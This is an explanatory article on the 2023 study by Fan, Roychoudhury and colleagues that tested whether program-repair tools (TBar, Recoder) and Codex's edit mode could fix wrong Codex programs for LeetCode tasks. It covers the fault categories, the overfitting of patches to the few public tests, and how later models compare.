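# "Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models": the 2023 study by Zhiyu Fan, Abhik Roychoudhury and colleagues

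## Program repair and code-writing models before the study

Automated program repair software changes a faulty program until it meets a given standard of correctness, usually a set of tests. In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2022) asked whether such software could fix incorrect programs written by a language model. They tested Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, on LMDefects, a set of tasks they collected from the programming contest site LeetCode. The paper appeared in 2023 at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE).

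Three of the five authors, Zhiyu Fan, Martin Mirchev and Abhik Roychoudhury, worked at the National University of Singapore. Xiang Gao was at Beihang University in Beijing and Shin Hwei Tan at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. They came to language models from program repair. Roychoudhury had helped make SemFix, a 2013 repair tool whose paper won a ten-year Most Influential Paper award at ICSE 2023, the conference where the study appeared. He had also recently launched a five-year research programme on repair, according to NUS Computing's *Provost’s Chair Professor Abhik Roychoudhury wins the Most Influential Paper at ICSE* (2023). The group therefore had some stake in a result favourable to program repair, though other researchers had built the two repair tools in the study, TBar and Recoder.

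### How test-driven repair works

A repair tool relies on tests because it rarely has a full description of what a program should do. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program would give. At least one test fails, exposing the fault, and the passing tests record behaviour that the repair must not break. Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe the usual procedure in a survey of the field. The tool ranks the lines of the program by how likely they are to contain the error, generates candidate patches for the most suspicious lines, and runs the tests on each patched program. It stops at the first patch that passes every test, or when time runs out.

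The ranking step, fault localization, needs only a record of which tests run which lines. *SemFix* (Nguyen, Qi and colleagues, 2013) works through an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance program. A short function takes three numbers, `inhibit` (0 or 1), `up_sep` and `down_sep`. It sets `bias`, then returns 1 if `bias` is larger than `down_sep` and 0 otherwise. When `inhibit` is 1, the function should set `bias` to `up_sep + 100`. The faulty version sets it to `down_sep` instead, so the function returns 0 whenever `inhibit` is 1, because no number is larger than itself. Two of the five tests fail.

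SemFix uses the Tarantula formula to score how suspicious each statement is. The score is F / (P + F), where F is the share of failing tests that run the statement and P is the share of passing tests that run it.

| Statement | Failing tests that run it (of 2) | Passing tests that run it (of 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bias = down_sep` (the fault) | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| `return 0` | 2 | 2 | 0.60 |
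| the two `if` conditions | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| `bias = up_sep` | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `return 1` | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The faulty line ranks highest, so the tool tries to change that line first. The method depends on comparing passing and failing runs. If a program fails all its tests, there are no passing runs to compare with, and every line the tests execute looks equally suspicious. This matters for LeetCode, where a task comes with only one to three example tests.

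### Three families of repair tools

Once a repair tool has identified a suspicious line, it needs new code to put there. Repair tools fall into three families according to where that code comes from.

Search-based tools make many small edits and test the results. The best known is GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009. It keeps a population of variants of the faulty program. To create new variants, it deletes statements, inserts or swaps in statements copied from elsewhere in the program, and joins halves of two variants. It scores each variant by the tests it passes, with separate weights for tests that used to pass and tests that used to fail, and keeps the high scorers for the next round. The method scales to large programs; Gao and colleagues cite a cost of about eight dollars for fixing one real defect. But it relies on the right code already existing somewhere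 in the program. The function above doesn't contain the expression `up_sep + 100`, so copying statements within that function can't produce it. Other search-based tools, such as TBar, draw their edits from a list of fix patterns that programmers commonly use, such as checking that an object exists before the program uses it. This keeps the search small but misses any fix that is not on the list.

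Constraint-based tools work out what the missing code must do and then build it. SemFix replaces the right-hand side of the suspicious line with an unknown function *f* of the three inputs. It runs each test normally up to that line, then follows both possible branches to find which values of *f* would lead to the expected output. In the example, three tests reach the line, all with `inhibit` set to 1, and each puts a condition on *f*. When `up_sep` is 11 and `down_sep` is 110, the expected output is 1, so *f* must be greater than 110. When `up_sep` is 0 and `down_sep` is 100, the expected output is 0, so *f* must be at most 100. When `up_sep` is −20 and `down_sep` is 60, the expected output is 1, so *f* must be greater than 60.

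The tool now looks for the simplest expression that meets all three conditions. No constant does, because it would have to be both above 110 and at most 100. The tool next allows one addition, and a solver finds `up_sep + 100`, which gives 111, 100 and 80.

Nguyen and colleagues compared SemFix with GenProg on 90 faulty programs, with 50 tests each and a limit of four minutes. SemFix repaired 48 and GenProg 16. On the 14 faults that involved a wrong arithmetic expression, SemFix repaired six and GenProg none, as expected, since GenProg can only copy existing code. However, these faults were planted, mostly in programs of a few hundred lines. On nine real faults in the GNU core utilities (standard command-line programs), each tool repaired four, though SemFix was faster.

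SemFix changes only one statement, and 15 of the 42 programs it failed to repair needed changes to more than one line. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury took up that limit in 2016 with *Angelix*. They explain that fixes in several places are much harder because changing one place alters how the rest of the program runs, and so which changes the other places need. Their example is a crash whose fix requires adding a check before a memory allocation and removing an earlier `if` statement. If the earlier statement stays, a variable gets overwritten and the new check does not prevent the crash. Angelix puts unknowns at several suspicious places at once and records which combinations of values would make each test pass, along with the state of the program's variables at each place. It then builds expressions that produce those values. On a benchmark of large real programs, it generated 28 repairs,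 compared with 11 for GenProg and 31 for SPR, a search-based tool from 2015 that edits only one place. Five of the Angelix repairs fixed faults in several places that existing tools had not fixed.

Learning-based repair tools, such as Recoder, train a model on pairs of faulty and fixed code, taken from patches that programmers wrote for past bugs, and apply it to new faults. Many treat repair as translation from the faulty program to the fixed one. These tools don't need a handwritten list of edits, but the code they produce may not compile. Gao and colleagues argue that such models learn only what different projects have in common, which is syntax and frequent mistakes such as division by zero, and mostly miss the logic specific to one program.

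### Overfitting

All three families share a weakness because they normally take passing the tests as their goal. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a later article whose authors include Roychoudhury and Tan, gives a small example. Two tests require an input of 2 to give 4 and an input of 3 to give 9. The faulty program computes `input + input`, so it passes the first test but fails the second, returning 6.

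Suppose a program should square its input, and its two tests check that 2 returns 4 and 3 returns 9. One patch could return 4 when the input is 2 and 9 when it is 3. A programmer would want `input * input`, but both patches pass the tests. Repair researchers call the first case overfitting, because the patched program passes the tests that guided the repair but fails on other inputs.

A common remedy is to prefer short patches, because a short expression has less room for special cases. That works here, since `input * input` is the shorter of the two. But a short patch can still be wrong. The expression `5 * input - 6` looks general and also gives 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. Only a further test would expose the error, such as an input of 5, for which it returns 19 instead of 25.

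Fan and colleagues score repairs as plausible or correct. A plausible patch makes the program pass the public tests, the few examples printed with a LeetCode task. A correct patch also makes it pass the private tests, the hidden ones that LeetCode runs on every submission. In the example above, if the tests for 2 and 3 were public and a test for 5 were private, all three patches would be plausible but only `input * input` would be correct. This definition of "correct" is somewhat lenient. In their survey, Gao and colleagues reserve the word for a patch that behaves the same way as a human developer's fix. The LeetCode study instead uses a second, larger set of tests, which is practical because it needs no human judge.

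Overfitting was a known problem by 2022. In the SemFix experiments, the number of repaired programs fell from 56 to 48 as the number of tests rose from 10 to 50, which Nguyen and colleagues took partly as a sign that repairs made with few tests may fail others. A cruder form of overfitting is to remove whatever makes the tests fail. Mechtaev and colleagues found that 45% of SPR's repairs and 21% of their own tool's deleted functionality, for instance by adding a condition that is never true. *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* was the title of a 2019 talk on a decade of program repair by Weimer, Nguyen and Le Goues, three of GenProg's creators.

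### Codex and its early scores

The code that needed repairing came from a quite different line of work. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took OpenAI's GPT language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code from GitHub. The result was Codex. A separate production version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. (The name has since moved on: in May 2025 OpenAI, on its page *Evaluating large language models trained on code*, announced a cloud-based software engineering agent called Codex, which is another product.)

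Codex took the beginning of a program, typically a function's name and a description of its purpose, and generated the rest piece by piece. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that OpenAI wrote to test it, Codex solved 28.8% with a single attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 70.2% of the problems. Chen and colleagues also tested it on descriptions that chained simple steps, such as putting a text in lower case and then removing every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

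Contest problems were much harder. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), had introduced a benchmark of 10,000 Python problems at introductory, interview and competition level, with more than 130,000 test cases. Fan and colleagues cite Codex's results on it as evidence that success rates were still low. Codex solved 24.52% of introductory tasks and 3.08% of competition tasks within five tries. The original table shows that even these scores were higher than Codex would have achieved with five unfiltered tries. OpenAI's researchers generated 1,000 programs per task, kept those that passed the three example tests in the task description, and drew the five tries from those.

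| What counts as an attempt | Introductory | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 program, unscreened | 4.14% | 0.02% |
| 5 programs, unscreened | 9.65% | 0.09% |
| 100 programs, unscreened | 20.20% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 programs, unscreened | 25.02% | 3.23% |
| 1 program, after screening 1,000 on the example tests | 22.78% | 3.04% |
| 5 programs, after screening 1,000 on the example tests | 24.52% | 3.08% |

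Five ordinary tries thus solved fewer than one introductory task in ten, and fewer than one competition task in a thousand. (Fan and colleagues used a later version of Codex, so the table gives only a rough idea of the model they worked with.) Screening programs against three example tests raised the success rate of a single answer from 4.14% to 22.78% without changing the model. But screening can only find a correct program if the model has generated one, and for three quarters of the introductory tasks, all 1,000 programs were wrong.

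That left an opening for repair, which can in principle turn a near miss into a right answer. The two technologies seemed to have complementary strengths. Codex wrote whole programs of any length, with loops, data structures and helper functions, but never ran them. Fan and colleagues attributed its low success rate to handling code as a string of symbols, without a deep understanding of what the program would do. Repair tools ran every candidate against the tests, and some reasoned formally about its behaviour, but they mostly produced one-line changes. This is partly because combining edits greatly increases the number of candidates. If a tool has 1,000 possible edits to a program, it has about half a million pairs of edits, and each candidate needs at least one round of tests. Gao and colleagues report that the repair systems of the day fixed 11–19% of defects in real software.

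Repair tools assume that a program is almost right, so their fit with Codex depended on whether its faulty programs were close to correct. The assumption is usually fair for code written by professionals but poor for code written by beginners. Gao and colleagues note that student assignments can be far more than a few edits away from a working program. Nobody had yet examined in detail whether Codex's failures were more like those of professionals or beginners.

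## What was wrong with Codex's programs

More than half of Codex's faulty programs used a method that could not solve the task. Only 13% needed a change in a single place, the kind of fault that repair tools handled best.

### Collecting the programs

Fan and colleagues built a new dataset, LMDefects, because existing collections of programming tasks had two drawbacks for their study. Codex's training code from GitHub included solutions to many older contest problems, so Codex might simply have reproduced them. Some collections, including HumanEval, also lacked the example tests that repair tools need. LMDefects draws on LeetCode contests held between 4 July 2021 and 6 April 2022, after Codex's training data ended in June 2021.

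LeetCode held 60 contests in that period, each with one easy task, two medium tasks and one hard task. The researchers took the easy task and the first medium task from each contest. They skipped the hard tasks because Codex still struggled with them, and dropped seven medium tasks that required a custom data structure. This left 60 easy and 53 medium tasks.

For each task, Codex received the first line of a Java function and the task description, but not the example tests. It generated 50 candidate programs, and the researchers kept the five to which the model assigned the highest probability. They ran no tests to choose these five, unlike OpenAI for its screened scores on APPS. A task counted as solved if at least one of the five programs passed all the public and private tests. Codex solved 46 tasks, leaving five wrong programs for each of the other 67, or 335 in total.

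Tasks newer than one model's training data soon predate the training cutoffs of later models. In *ConDefects*, Wu and Zhang (2023) took the same precaution with faults made by people, collecting 1,254 Java and 1,625 Python programs that contestants had submitted to the site AtCoder between October 2021 and September 2023. Researchers can filter the collection by date to find tasks that a given model has not seen. But in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) list a training cutoff of 30 September 2023 for OpenAI's model o3-mini, which is late enough to cover all of ConDefects. They keep adding problems to their own benchmark and capture each one during the contest, before any solutions appear online.

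### What the corrections showed

Two authors wrote the smallest correction they could find for each wrong program, using other people's LeetCode solutions as a guide, and cross-checked the results. The size and type of the correction determined the program's category.

| Kind of fault | Example | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned algorithm | The program uses a standard technique that doesn't suit the task | 191 | 57% |
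| Multi-hunk | Two separate loops go through lists when they should go through sets | 62 | 18.5% |
| Single-hunk | A condition tests for "less than" instead of "not equal" | 45 | 13.4% |
| Syntax error | The program breaks off in the middle of a line | 37 | 11% |

A program with a misaligned algorithm needs rewriting, which a repair tool that makes small edits can't do. Programs with syntax errors don't compile, so they can't run the tests that guide a repair. The remaining 107 programs had single-hunk or multi-hunk faults and were realistic targets, but the tools fixed only some of them.

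One example of a misaligned algorithm comes from `minimumOperations`, a task in an early 2022 contest. The goal is to find the smallest number of changes that would make a list of positive whole numbers alternate. In an alternating list, each number equals the one two places before it and differs from its neighbour, as in 1, 2, 1, 2.

The numbers in odd positions must all be the same, and so must the numbers in even positions. The program should find the most common value in each group, keep those numbers and change the rest. If both groups have the same most common value, one of them has to use its second most common value instead, and the program should pick whichever option needs fewer changes.

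Codex instead used dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Its program keeps an array called `dp` with one entry for each position in the list. It sets the first entry to 0 and the second to 1, whatever the numbers are. Each later entry is normally one more than the entry before it. If the current number equals the one two places back, the program instead adds one to the entry two places back when that gives a smaller result.

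For the list 1, 2, 1, 2, the program computes the entries 0, 1, 1, 2 and returns 2. The right answer is 0, because the list already alternates. The program adds a change even when none is needed, and it never checks whether neighbouring numbers differ. For a list of one number, it crashes when it tries to set the second entry. Correcting the starting values would not be enough, because the answer depends on how often each value occurs in the whole list, which the program never counts.

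Fan and colleagues suspected that the function's name had misled Codex. They searched GitHub for `minimumOperations` and found several functions that used dynamic programming. They also cited 2022 work by Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, who had noticed that Codex tended to rely on function names. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. A more direct test would be to rename the function and see whether Codex used a different method.

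The study lists three warning signs of a misaligned algorithm: telltale names, nearly identical blocks of code, and helper functions irrelevant to the task. A reviewer can look for all three without running the program. They are only hints, though, because many correct programs also have, for example, an array called `dp`.

### Why the first version found mostly syntax errors

*Improving automatically generated code from Codex via Automated Program Repair*, a preprint of May 2022, reported very different figures. In that version, 47% of the wrong programs had syntax errors and 33% had misaligned algorithms.

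| Kind of fault | Preprint, easy tasks | Preprint, medium tasks | Preprint, all | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 52 | 116 | 168 | 37 |
| Misaligned algorithm | 26 | 92 | 118 | 191 |
| Multi-hunk | 14 | 23 | 37 | 62 |
| Single-hunk | 23 | 9 | 32 | 45 |
| Total | 115 | 240 | 355 | 335 |

Much of the difference came from the 256-token limit that the researchers set on each program for the preprint. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and any program that needed more than 256 was cut off. The researchers also had Codex stop whenever it produced certain strings, including the two slashes that begin a Java comment, so a comment inside a function could also leave the program unfinished. Incomplete programs accounted for 127 of the 168 syntax errors.

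For the published version, Fan and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, and the number of incomplete programs fell to 24. Codex solved 46 tasks instead of 42. The number of misaligned algorithms rose from 118 to 191, presumably because many programs that had been cut off could now finish but used the wrong method.

The preprint had recommended building knowledge of programming syntax into language models. The longer limit removed most of the evidence for that recommendation. It also made the outlook for repair tools worse in one respect, because a tool may easily complete a program that was cut off but cannot easily replace a program's whole method.

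Fan and colleagues also changed how they treated mismatched brackets. In the published version, they repaired 23 such errors by hand, then reclassified the programs by whatever else was wrong with them. This makes sense for a study of repair, since a missing bracket may hide a more serious fault, but it lowers the share of programs with syntax errors. With those 23 programs added back, the share would be about 18% instead of 11%.

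In the preprint's figures, the types of fault also changed with difficulty, although the incomplete programs make the comparison less clear. Single-hunk faults, the easiest to repair, made up 20% of the wrong programs on easy tasks but less than 4% on medium tasks, so the most easily repaired programs came mostly from easy tasks. The share of wrong programs with misaligned algorithms rose from 23% on easy tasks to 38% on medium tasks.

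Output limits can still distort error counts. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) tested newer models on 83 contest problems and found 91 answers marked as compilation errors that contained no program that could be compiled. In some, the model had declined to attempt the problem. Some smaller models also used their entire token limit on reasoning before they wrote any code.

### Did Codex make the same mistakes as people?

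Fan and colleagues concluded that Codex's programs shared common mistakes with programs written by people, and took this as a sign that existing repair tools might work on Codex's programs. They based this conclusion on a comparison with Codeflaws, a 2017 benchmark of wrong programs submitted by contest participants, which Tan and Roychoudhury had helped create. Both datasets contain single-hunk and multi-hunk faults, and the single-hunk faults in both include wrong operators and wrong variables.

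This is weak evidence, because the researchers based their categories on those of Codeflaws, which made some overlap almost certain. They also didn't compare how often each kind of fault occurred. Two groups of programmers could make the same kinds of mistake, but if one usually mistyped an operator and the other usually picked the wrong algorithm, a repair tool would be far more useful to the first group.

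The claim also covers only single-hunk and multi-hunk faults, which account for 107 of the 335 programs. Fan and colleagues themselves described syntax errors and misaligned algorithms as particularly common in Codex's code.

Fan and colleagues may have exaggerated the share of misaligned algorithms by the way they chose programs. LMDefects includes wrong programs only from tasks on which all five of Codex's attempts failed, so if one attempt succeeded, the four failures were left out. Up to 184 wrong programs could be missing for this reason, and they may well have been closer to correct, since Codex found a working method for those tasks. The 57% figure therefore describes failures on the tasks that were hardest for Codex.

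Zheng and colleagues later made the missing comparison between a model's errors and people's, though with a much newer model. Experts in competitive programming examined 125 failed submissions by o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the people did, and 25 fewer in implementation logic. Only the people made errors in setting initial values or formatting input and output.

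o3-mini also failed on the problem's sample inputs 45 more times than people did. Human contestants can run their programs on these samples before submitting them, but neither o3-mini nor Codex could run code. Some of the difference between people and models therefore comes from their working conditions, and running the programs on the samples would catch these failures.

Other datasets are less suitable for this comparison. ConDefects contains only programs that were one line away from the same contestant's accepted answer, so it can't show how often people choose the wrong algorithm. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, state that models and people make different kinds of errors. But they produced the model errors in their dataset by asking two OpenAI models to insert errors from a prepared list of types, and they acknowledge that naturally occurring errors would be more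 realistic.

### Did syntax errors fade and wrong algorithms persist?

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues predicted that large commercial models would make fewer syntax errors in common programming languages over the following years. They expected misaligned algorithms to remain a problem because natural language is ambiguous.

The prediction about syntax has held up fairly well. Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2024), in *Understanding Defects in Generated Codes by Language Models*, examined 367 defects in HumanEval solutions from two older open models. Even these models' defects were mostly in what the program did or in its logic. *UniCode* (2025) found that newer models were proficient at syntax and failed mainly at understanding the problem and writing code that ran fast enough.

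Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, are more pessimistic. They studied 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, and concluded that even the largest models often make simple mistakes. But the seven models they tested were mostly small or old, and the results varied widely. Each model wrote five C++ programs for each of 1,651 contest problems. The general-purpose version of Qwen2.5 made 2,486 compilation errors and GPT-4.1-mini made 347. The newer and larger model they added, gpt-oss:120b, made 102, or at most about one for every 80 programs. The study excluded programs that ran but gave wrong answers or took too long, so it can't show whether syntax errors were more or less common than wrong algorithms.

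Nogueira and colleagues showed that a program that fails to compile often has other problems too. They gave the models feedback on their failed programs and let them try again. For six of the ten kinds of compilation error, this led to a fully correct program in only 12% to 15% of cases. Fan and colleagues had seen something similar in the programs whose brackets they repaired by hand.

Stronger models still make basic coding mistakes. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested models on writing programs for large optimization problems, such as routing goods through a network with limited capacity. Implementation errors, which include undefined variables, were the largest category of error for Gemini 3.1 Pro (35%) and Claude Fable 5 (32%). For Claude Opus 4.6, the largest category was missing or wrong constraints (39%). These are shares of each model's errors, so a high figure doesn't mean the model made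 many implementation errors.

The prediction about algorithms has held up less well on contest problems. In June 2025 it still looked right, because none of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested solved any of the hardest problems in their test. Later that year, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025).

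By June 2026, many older contest problems had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. *BenchEvolver* (2026) found this for 57 of the 80 hard problems it checked in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that draws partly on LeetCode. It then created harder variants and combined them with the most difficult original problems. GPT-5.5 scored highest on this set, at 62.6%. Models still fail on contest-style problems, but only on much harder ones than those Codex failed on.

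Ambiguity, the reason Lyu and colleagues gave, doesn't fit the Codex study well, because contest tasks are written to be precise. The description of `minimumOperations` defines an alternating list with two formulas, and Codex still chose a method that ignored one of them. Its problem was finding a suitable algorithm, and later models are much better at that.

Ambiguity matters more in ordinary software work, where a request may leave out something the user wants. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of programming tasks, added a missing requirement to the instructions for a task that no system had solved in the original version. All five systems tested then solved it. The leading models solved about 99% of the tasks on the revised benchmark.

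## What the repair tools and Codex's edit mode could fix

TBar and Recoder together solved nine of the 67 tasks that Codex had failed, raising the total from 46 to 55 of 113. Codex's edit mode fixed more programs than either tool, though it worked under different conditions. All the fixed programs were among the 107 with single-hunk or multi-hunk faults, and most of those 107 remained incorrect.

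### How TBar and Recoder write patches

Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2019) gathered 35 fix templates from earlier repair research and built TBar, a tool that tries them one after another. One template swaps an operator for another of the same kind, such as `>` for `>=`. Another deletes the statement suspected of being faulty. TBar starts with the statement most likely to be faulty, goes through its parts and applies the templates that fit. Some templates need new code, such as a different variable. TBar takes this code only from the file it is repairing, and tries the code closest to the fault first.

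Recoder learned its edits from about 83,000 patches in Java projects on GitHub, each of which changed or added a single statement (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Syntax-Guided Edit Decoder for Neural Program Repair*). It works on a program's syntax tree, which breaks each statement into nested parts. A method call, for example, has one branch for the method's name and one for each value passed to it. Recoder can replace a branch of the faulty statement or insert a new statement before that statement. It builds the new code from Java's grammar rules or copies a branch from the same function, so its patches always have valid syntax. Where a patch needs a name specific to the program, Recoder leaves a blank and then tries every name that would fit.

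Editing a branch leaves far fewer options than rewriting a statement. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a 13-token statement with one wrong token. A model that rewrites the whole statement from a vocabulary of *n* tokens has roughly *n*¹³ sequences to choose from, while one that picks one token and a replacement for it has 13*n* options. If *n* is 1,000, that means 13,000 options instead of 10³⁹.

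Fan and colleagues chose TBar and Recoder because both were open source and had the best published results on Defects4J, a benchmark of real faults in Java projects. Recoder had fixed 51 of the 395 faults, nine more than TBar. For the LeetCode programs, the researchers kept the default settings but gave each tool 15 minutes per program, a limit they took from earlier work on repairing student assignments. The tools' creators had allowed three hours for TBar and five for Recoder. The shorter limit probably mattered less than it seems, because LeetCode solutions are tiny and their public tests run quickly.

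### Few plausible patches were correct

Both tools stopped at the first plausible patch, and the researchers then submitted the patched program to LeetCode to check it against the private tests. TBar produced 38 plausible patches, of which nine were correct. Recoder produced 36, of which 11 were correct. TBar did worse on medium tasks, where three of its 22 plausible patches were correct, than on easy tasks, where six of 16 were.

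TBar had done better on Defects4J, where 43 of its 81 plausible patches were correct, even though Liu and colleagues used a stricter standard there and compared each patch with the developer's fix. The drop is probably due to overfitting. Defects4J includes the test suites that the projects' developers wrote, whereas a LeetCode task has one to three public tests, which many wrong patches can pass.

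Stopping early makes this worse, because once a tool finds a wrong patch that passes the tests, it never reaches a correct patch further down its list. This may explain some of TBar's failures. For example, only Recoder fixed one program, where it shortened a condition of the form `a && b` to `a`, even though TBar has a template for that change.

Codex's program `makeFancyString` shows a different limit. It should delete characters from a text so that no character appears three times in a row, but after each deletion it steps back two places instead of one.

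The paper prints only the lines around this fault, but the usual loop for the task starts at position 2 (Java counts from 0) and compares each character with the two before it. With such a loop, the program fails on the text `aaa` as follows:

1. At position 2, it finds three equal characters, deletes the last one and steps back to position 0.
2. The loop moves forward to position 1, as it does after every check.
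3. The program tries to read the character two places earlier, at position −1. There is no such position, so it crashes.

If the program steps back only one place, the loop moves forward to position 2 again. That is past the end of the remaining `aa`, so the program stops and returns the right answer.

Recoder made this fix by changing `i -= 2` to `i -= 1`. TBar has a template for replacing one literal (a value written directly into the code, such as 2) with another, but it couldn't find the right literal. It takes code only from the faulty file, which limits it more here than in a large project because a LeetCode solution contains so little code to copy.

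Recoder also fixed `wateringPlants` by inserting a missing `steps++`, which adds one to a counter. Fan and colleagues attribute TBar's failure on this program to the lack of a template for inserting statements. TBar does have some of these templates, but they cover only method calls and `return`, `try` and `if` statements, so it cannot insert a plain increment.

A task counted as solved if a tool fixed any of its five programs. TBar's nine correct patches solved six tasks, and Recoder's 11 solved eight. Together the tools solved only nine tasks because they mostly fixed the same programs.

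### Why neither tool fixed faults in several places

All of these correct patches were single-hunk. Neither tool fixed any of the 62 programs with multi-hunk faults.

Fan and colleagues blame this partly on fault localization, which scores each line separately and ignores how lines depend on each other. In one of their examples, a loop stops two characters before the end of a text because a condition inside it reads ahead. The correct fix simplifies the condition and lets the loop run to the end. If a tool extends only the loop, the program can read past the end of the text and crash, and if it simplifies only the condition, the program still skips the last two characters. Either change can fail the tests when made alone, so a tool that tries them separately may reject both.

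A better ranking would not have helped Recoder, however, because Zhu and colleagues designed it to change only one continuous block of code. TBar is slightly less limited because it can recognize a partial patch, one that makes some failing tests pass without breaking any others, and continue searching. But that requires several failing tests, and with at most three public tests, TBar can rarely detect partial progress.

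The study did not include a constraint-based tool such as Angelix, which can work out changes to several places at once. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether such tools would have repaired multi-hunk faults better.

### Three ways to ask for a fix

OpenAI had released edit mode in March 2022 as a free test version. A user supplied a program and an instruction, and the model returned an edited program. In its announcement, OpenAI recommended the feature for tasks such as reorganizing code, adding documentation and translating between programming languages, but did not mention fixing bugs.

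Fan and colleagues tried three instructions. The first was "Fix bug in the program", the second gave a line number ("Fix line 6"), and the third quoted a suspicious statement (`Fix "i -= 2;"`). For the two that named a location, they took the ten most suspicious statements in each program and asked for five edits of each, or 50 attempts in all.

| Correct fixes | Single-hunk (of 45) | Multi-hunk (of 62) | Total (of 107) |
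|---|---|---|---|
| TBar | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Recoder | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Edit mode, "Fix bug in the program" | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Edit mode, "Fix line N" | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Edit mode, "Fix" and the statement | 14 | 2 | 16 |

Edit mode with the quoted statement fixed 16 programs, eight of which Recoder also fixed. It fixed eight of the nine programs that TBar fixed, and Recoder fixed the ninth. Edit mode and Recoder therefore account for all 19 programs that the three tools repaired.

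Fan and colleagues suggest that edit mode outperformed Recoder because it had far more training data and could change code anywhere in the program. To illustrate the effect of training data, they cite a fix that sorts a list of digits in descending order by passing a small unnamed function to Java's sorting method. Recoder might not have learned to do that from its training patches. But edit mode differed from Recoder in many ways, and OpenAI had not documented how it worked, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered.

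### How much did fault localization help?

Quoting the suspicious statement produced 16 fixes, and giving no location produced 15. This difference is too small to show that the location helped, especially since the researchers had set the model to vary its answers randomly, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order. Fan and colleagues concluded in the preprint that guidance from tests made edit mode more effective, but in the published version they call the two results "nearly comparable".

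The instructions may have suited different faults. The instruction that quoted a statement led to more single-hunk fixes (14 against 11), while the general instruction led to more multi-hunk fixes (four against two). This may be because naming a statement focuses the model on a small area, but the numbers are very low.

Giving the model line numbers worked worse than giving it no location, although the line numbers came from the same ranking as the quoted statements. The form of the hint seems to have mattered at least as much as its content. The model probably had trouble finding the right line because it had to count.

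Even when edit mode was given a statement to fix, it often changed other code. Eight of the 16 correct fixes went beyond the given statement. One of these eight was to `construct2DArray`, which should arrange a list of numbers in a grid of *m* rows and *n* columns, and return an empty grid if the list has the wrong length. Codex's original program checked inside its loops whether the numbers had run out, so it detected a list that was too short but not one that was too long. Given three numbers and a grid of one row and two columns, it would fill the grid with the first two and ignore the third.

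The instruction to edit mode was to fix the line that began the outer loop, but that line was correct. Edit mode moved the check to the start of the function and made it compare the length of the list with *m* times *n*. A tool that edited only the named line could not have made this repair.

Knowing the exact location of a fault clearly helps template-based repair. Liu and colleagues found that TBar fixed 74 Defects4J faults when given each fault's exact location, and 43 when it used its own ranking of likely locations. Fan and colleagues did not make the same comparison for edit mode, so their study shows only how much a poor ranking, based on one to three tests, helped. The ranking also had few statements to choose from. The `minimumOperations` program described earlier has nine statements, so a list of the ten most suspicious would include all of them.

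### Combining patches from different tools

Many of the remaining programs needed several changes, and one tool might find a change that another missed. To see how often this happened, Fan and colleagues examined 58 programs that needed a combination of small fixes. They listed the operators, variables, literals and statements used in each hand-made correction (its "patch ingredients") and checked whether the tools' patches contained all of them.

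| Source of ingredients | Several fixes in one place (10 programs) | Similar fixes in several places (9) | Different fixes in several places (39) | All (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBar | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Edit mode | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| TBar and edit mode | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| TBar and Codex's other solutions | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Together, TBar and edit mode had every ingredient for nine programs, but only two of those needed both tools. For the other seven, one of the tools had every ingredient by itself.

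One program that needed both was `smallestNumber`, which rearranges the digits of a whole number to make the smallest possible value. Codex's program collected the digits in a loop that ran while the number was greater than zero, so it collected none from a negative number. TBar changed `n > 0` to `n != 0`, and the program passed the public tests. It still crashed on LeetCode because, when the input is 0, the loop never runs and the program tries to read the first entry of an empty list.

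The researchers then gave edit mode the instruction "Fix IndexOutOfBoundsException", using the name of the error that LeetCode had reported. Edit mode completed TBar's plausible but wrong patch by adding a check that the list was not empty.

This repair used information that TBar and Recoder did not have. The error message came from a submission to LeetCode, and the study otherwise used LeetCode's private tests only to judge finished patches. A programmer could use the same message, but a fair comparison would give it to every tool.

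Codex's other solutions to the same task were a richer source of code for repairs. In `minSteps`, the program had to count the letters that two words do not share, but it missed those left over from the first word. For `ab` and `bc`, it returned 1 instead of 2. After TBar removed a faulty branch, the program correctly counted the differences for each letter but did not add them up. Another Codex solution contained a loop that did this, and the program worked once the researchers copied in the loop and changed a variable name.

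For the 12 programs in the last row, Fan and colleagues already had the correct patch and looked for its parts, so these programs were not repaired automatically. A repair tool would have to choose the right parts without knowing the answer, put them in the right places, and rename variables where necessary. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, the same problem that had limited earlier tools to one-line changes.

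### Was the comparison fair?

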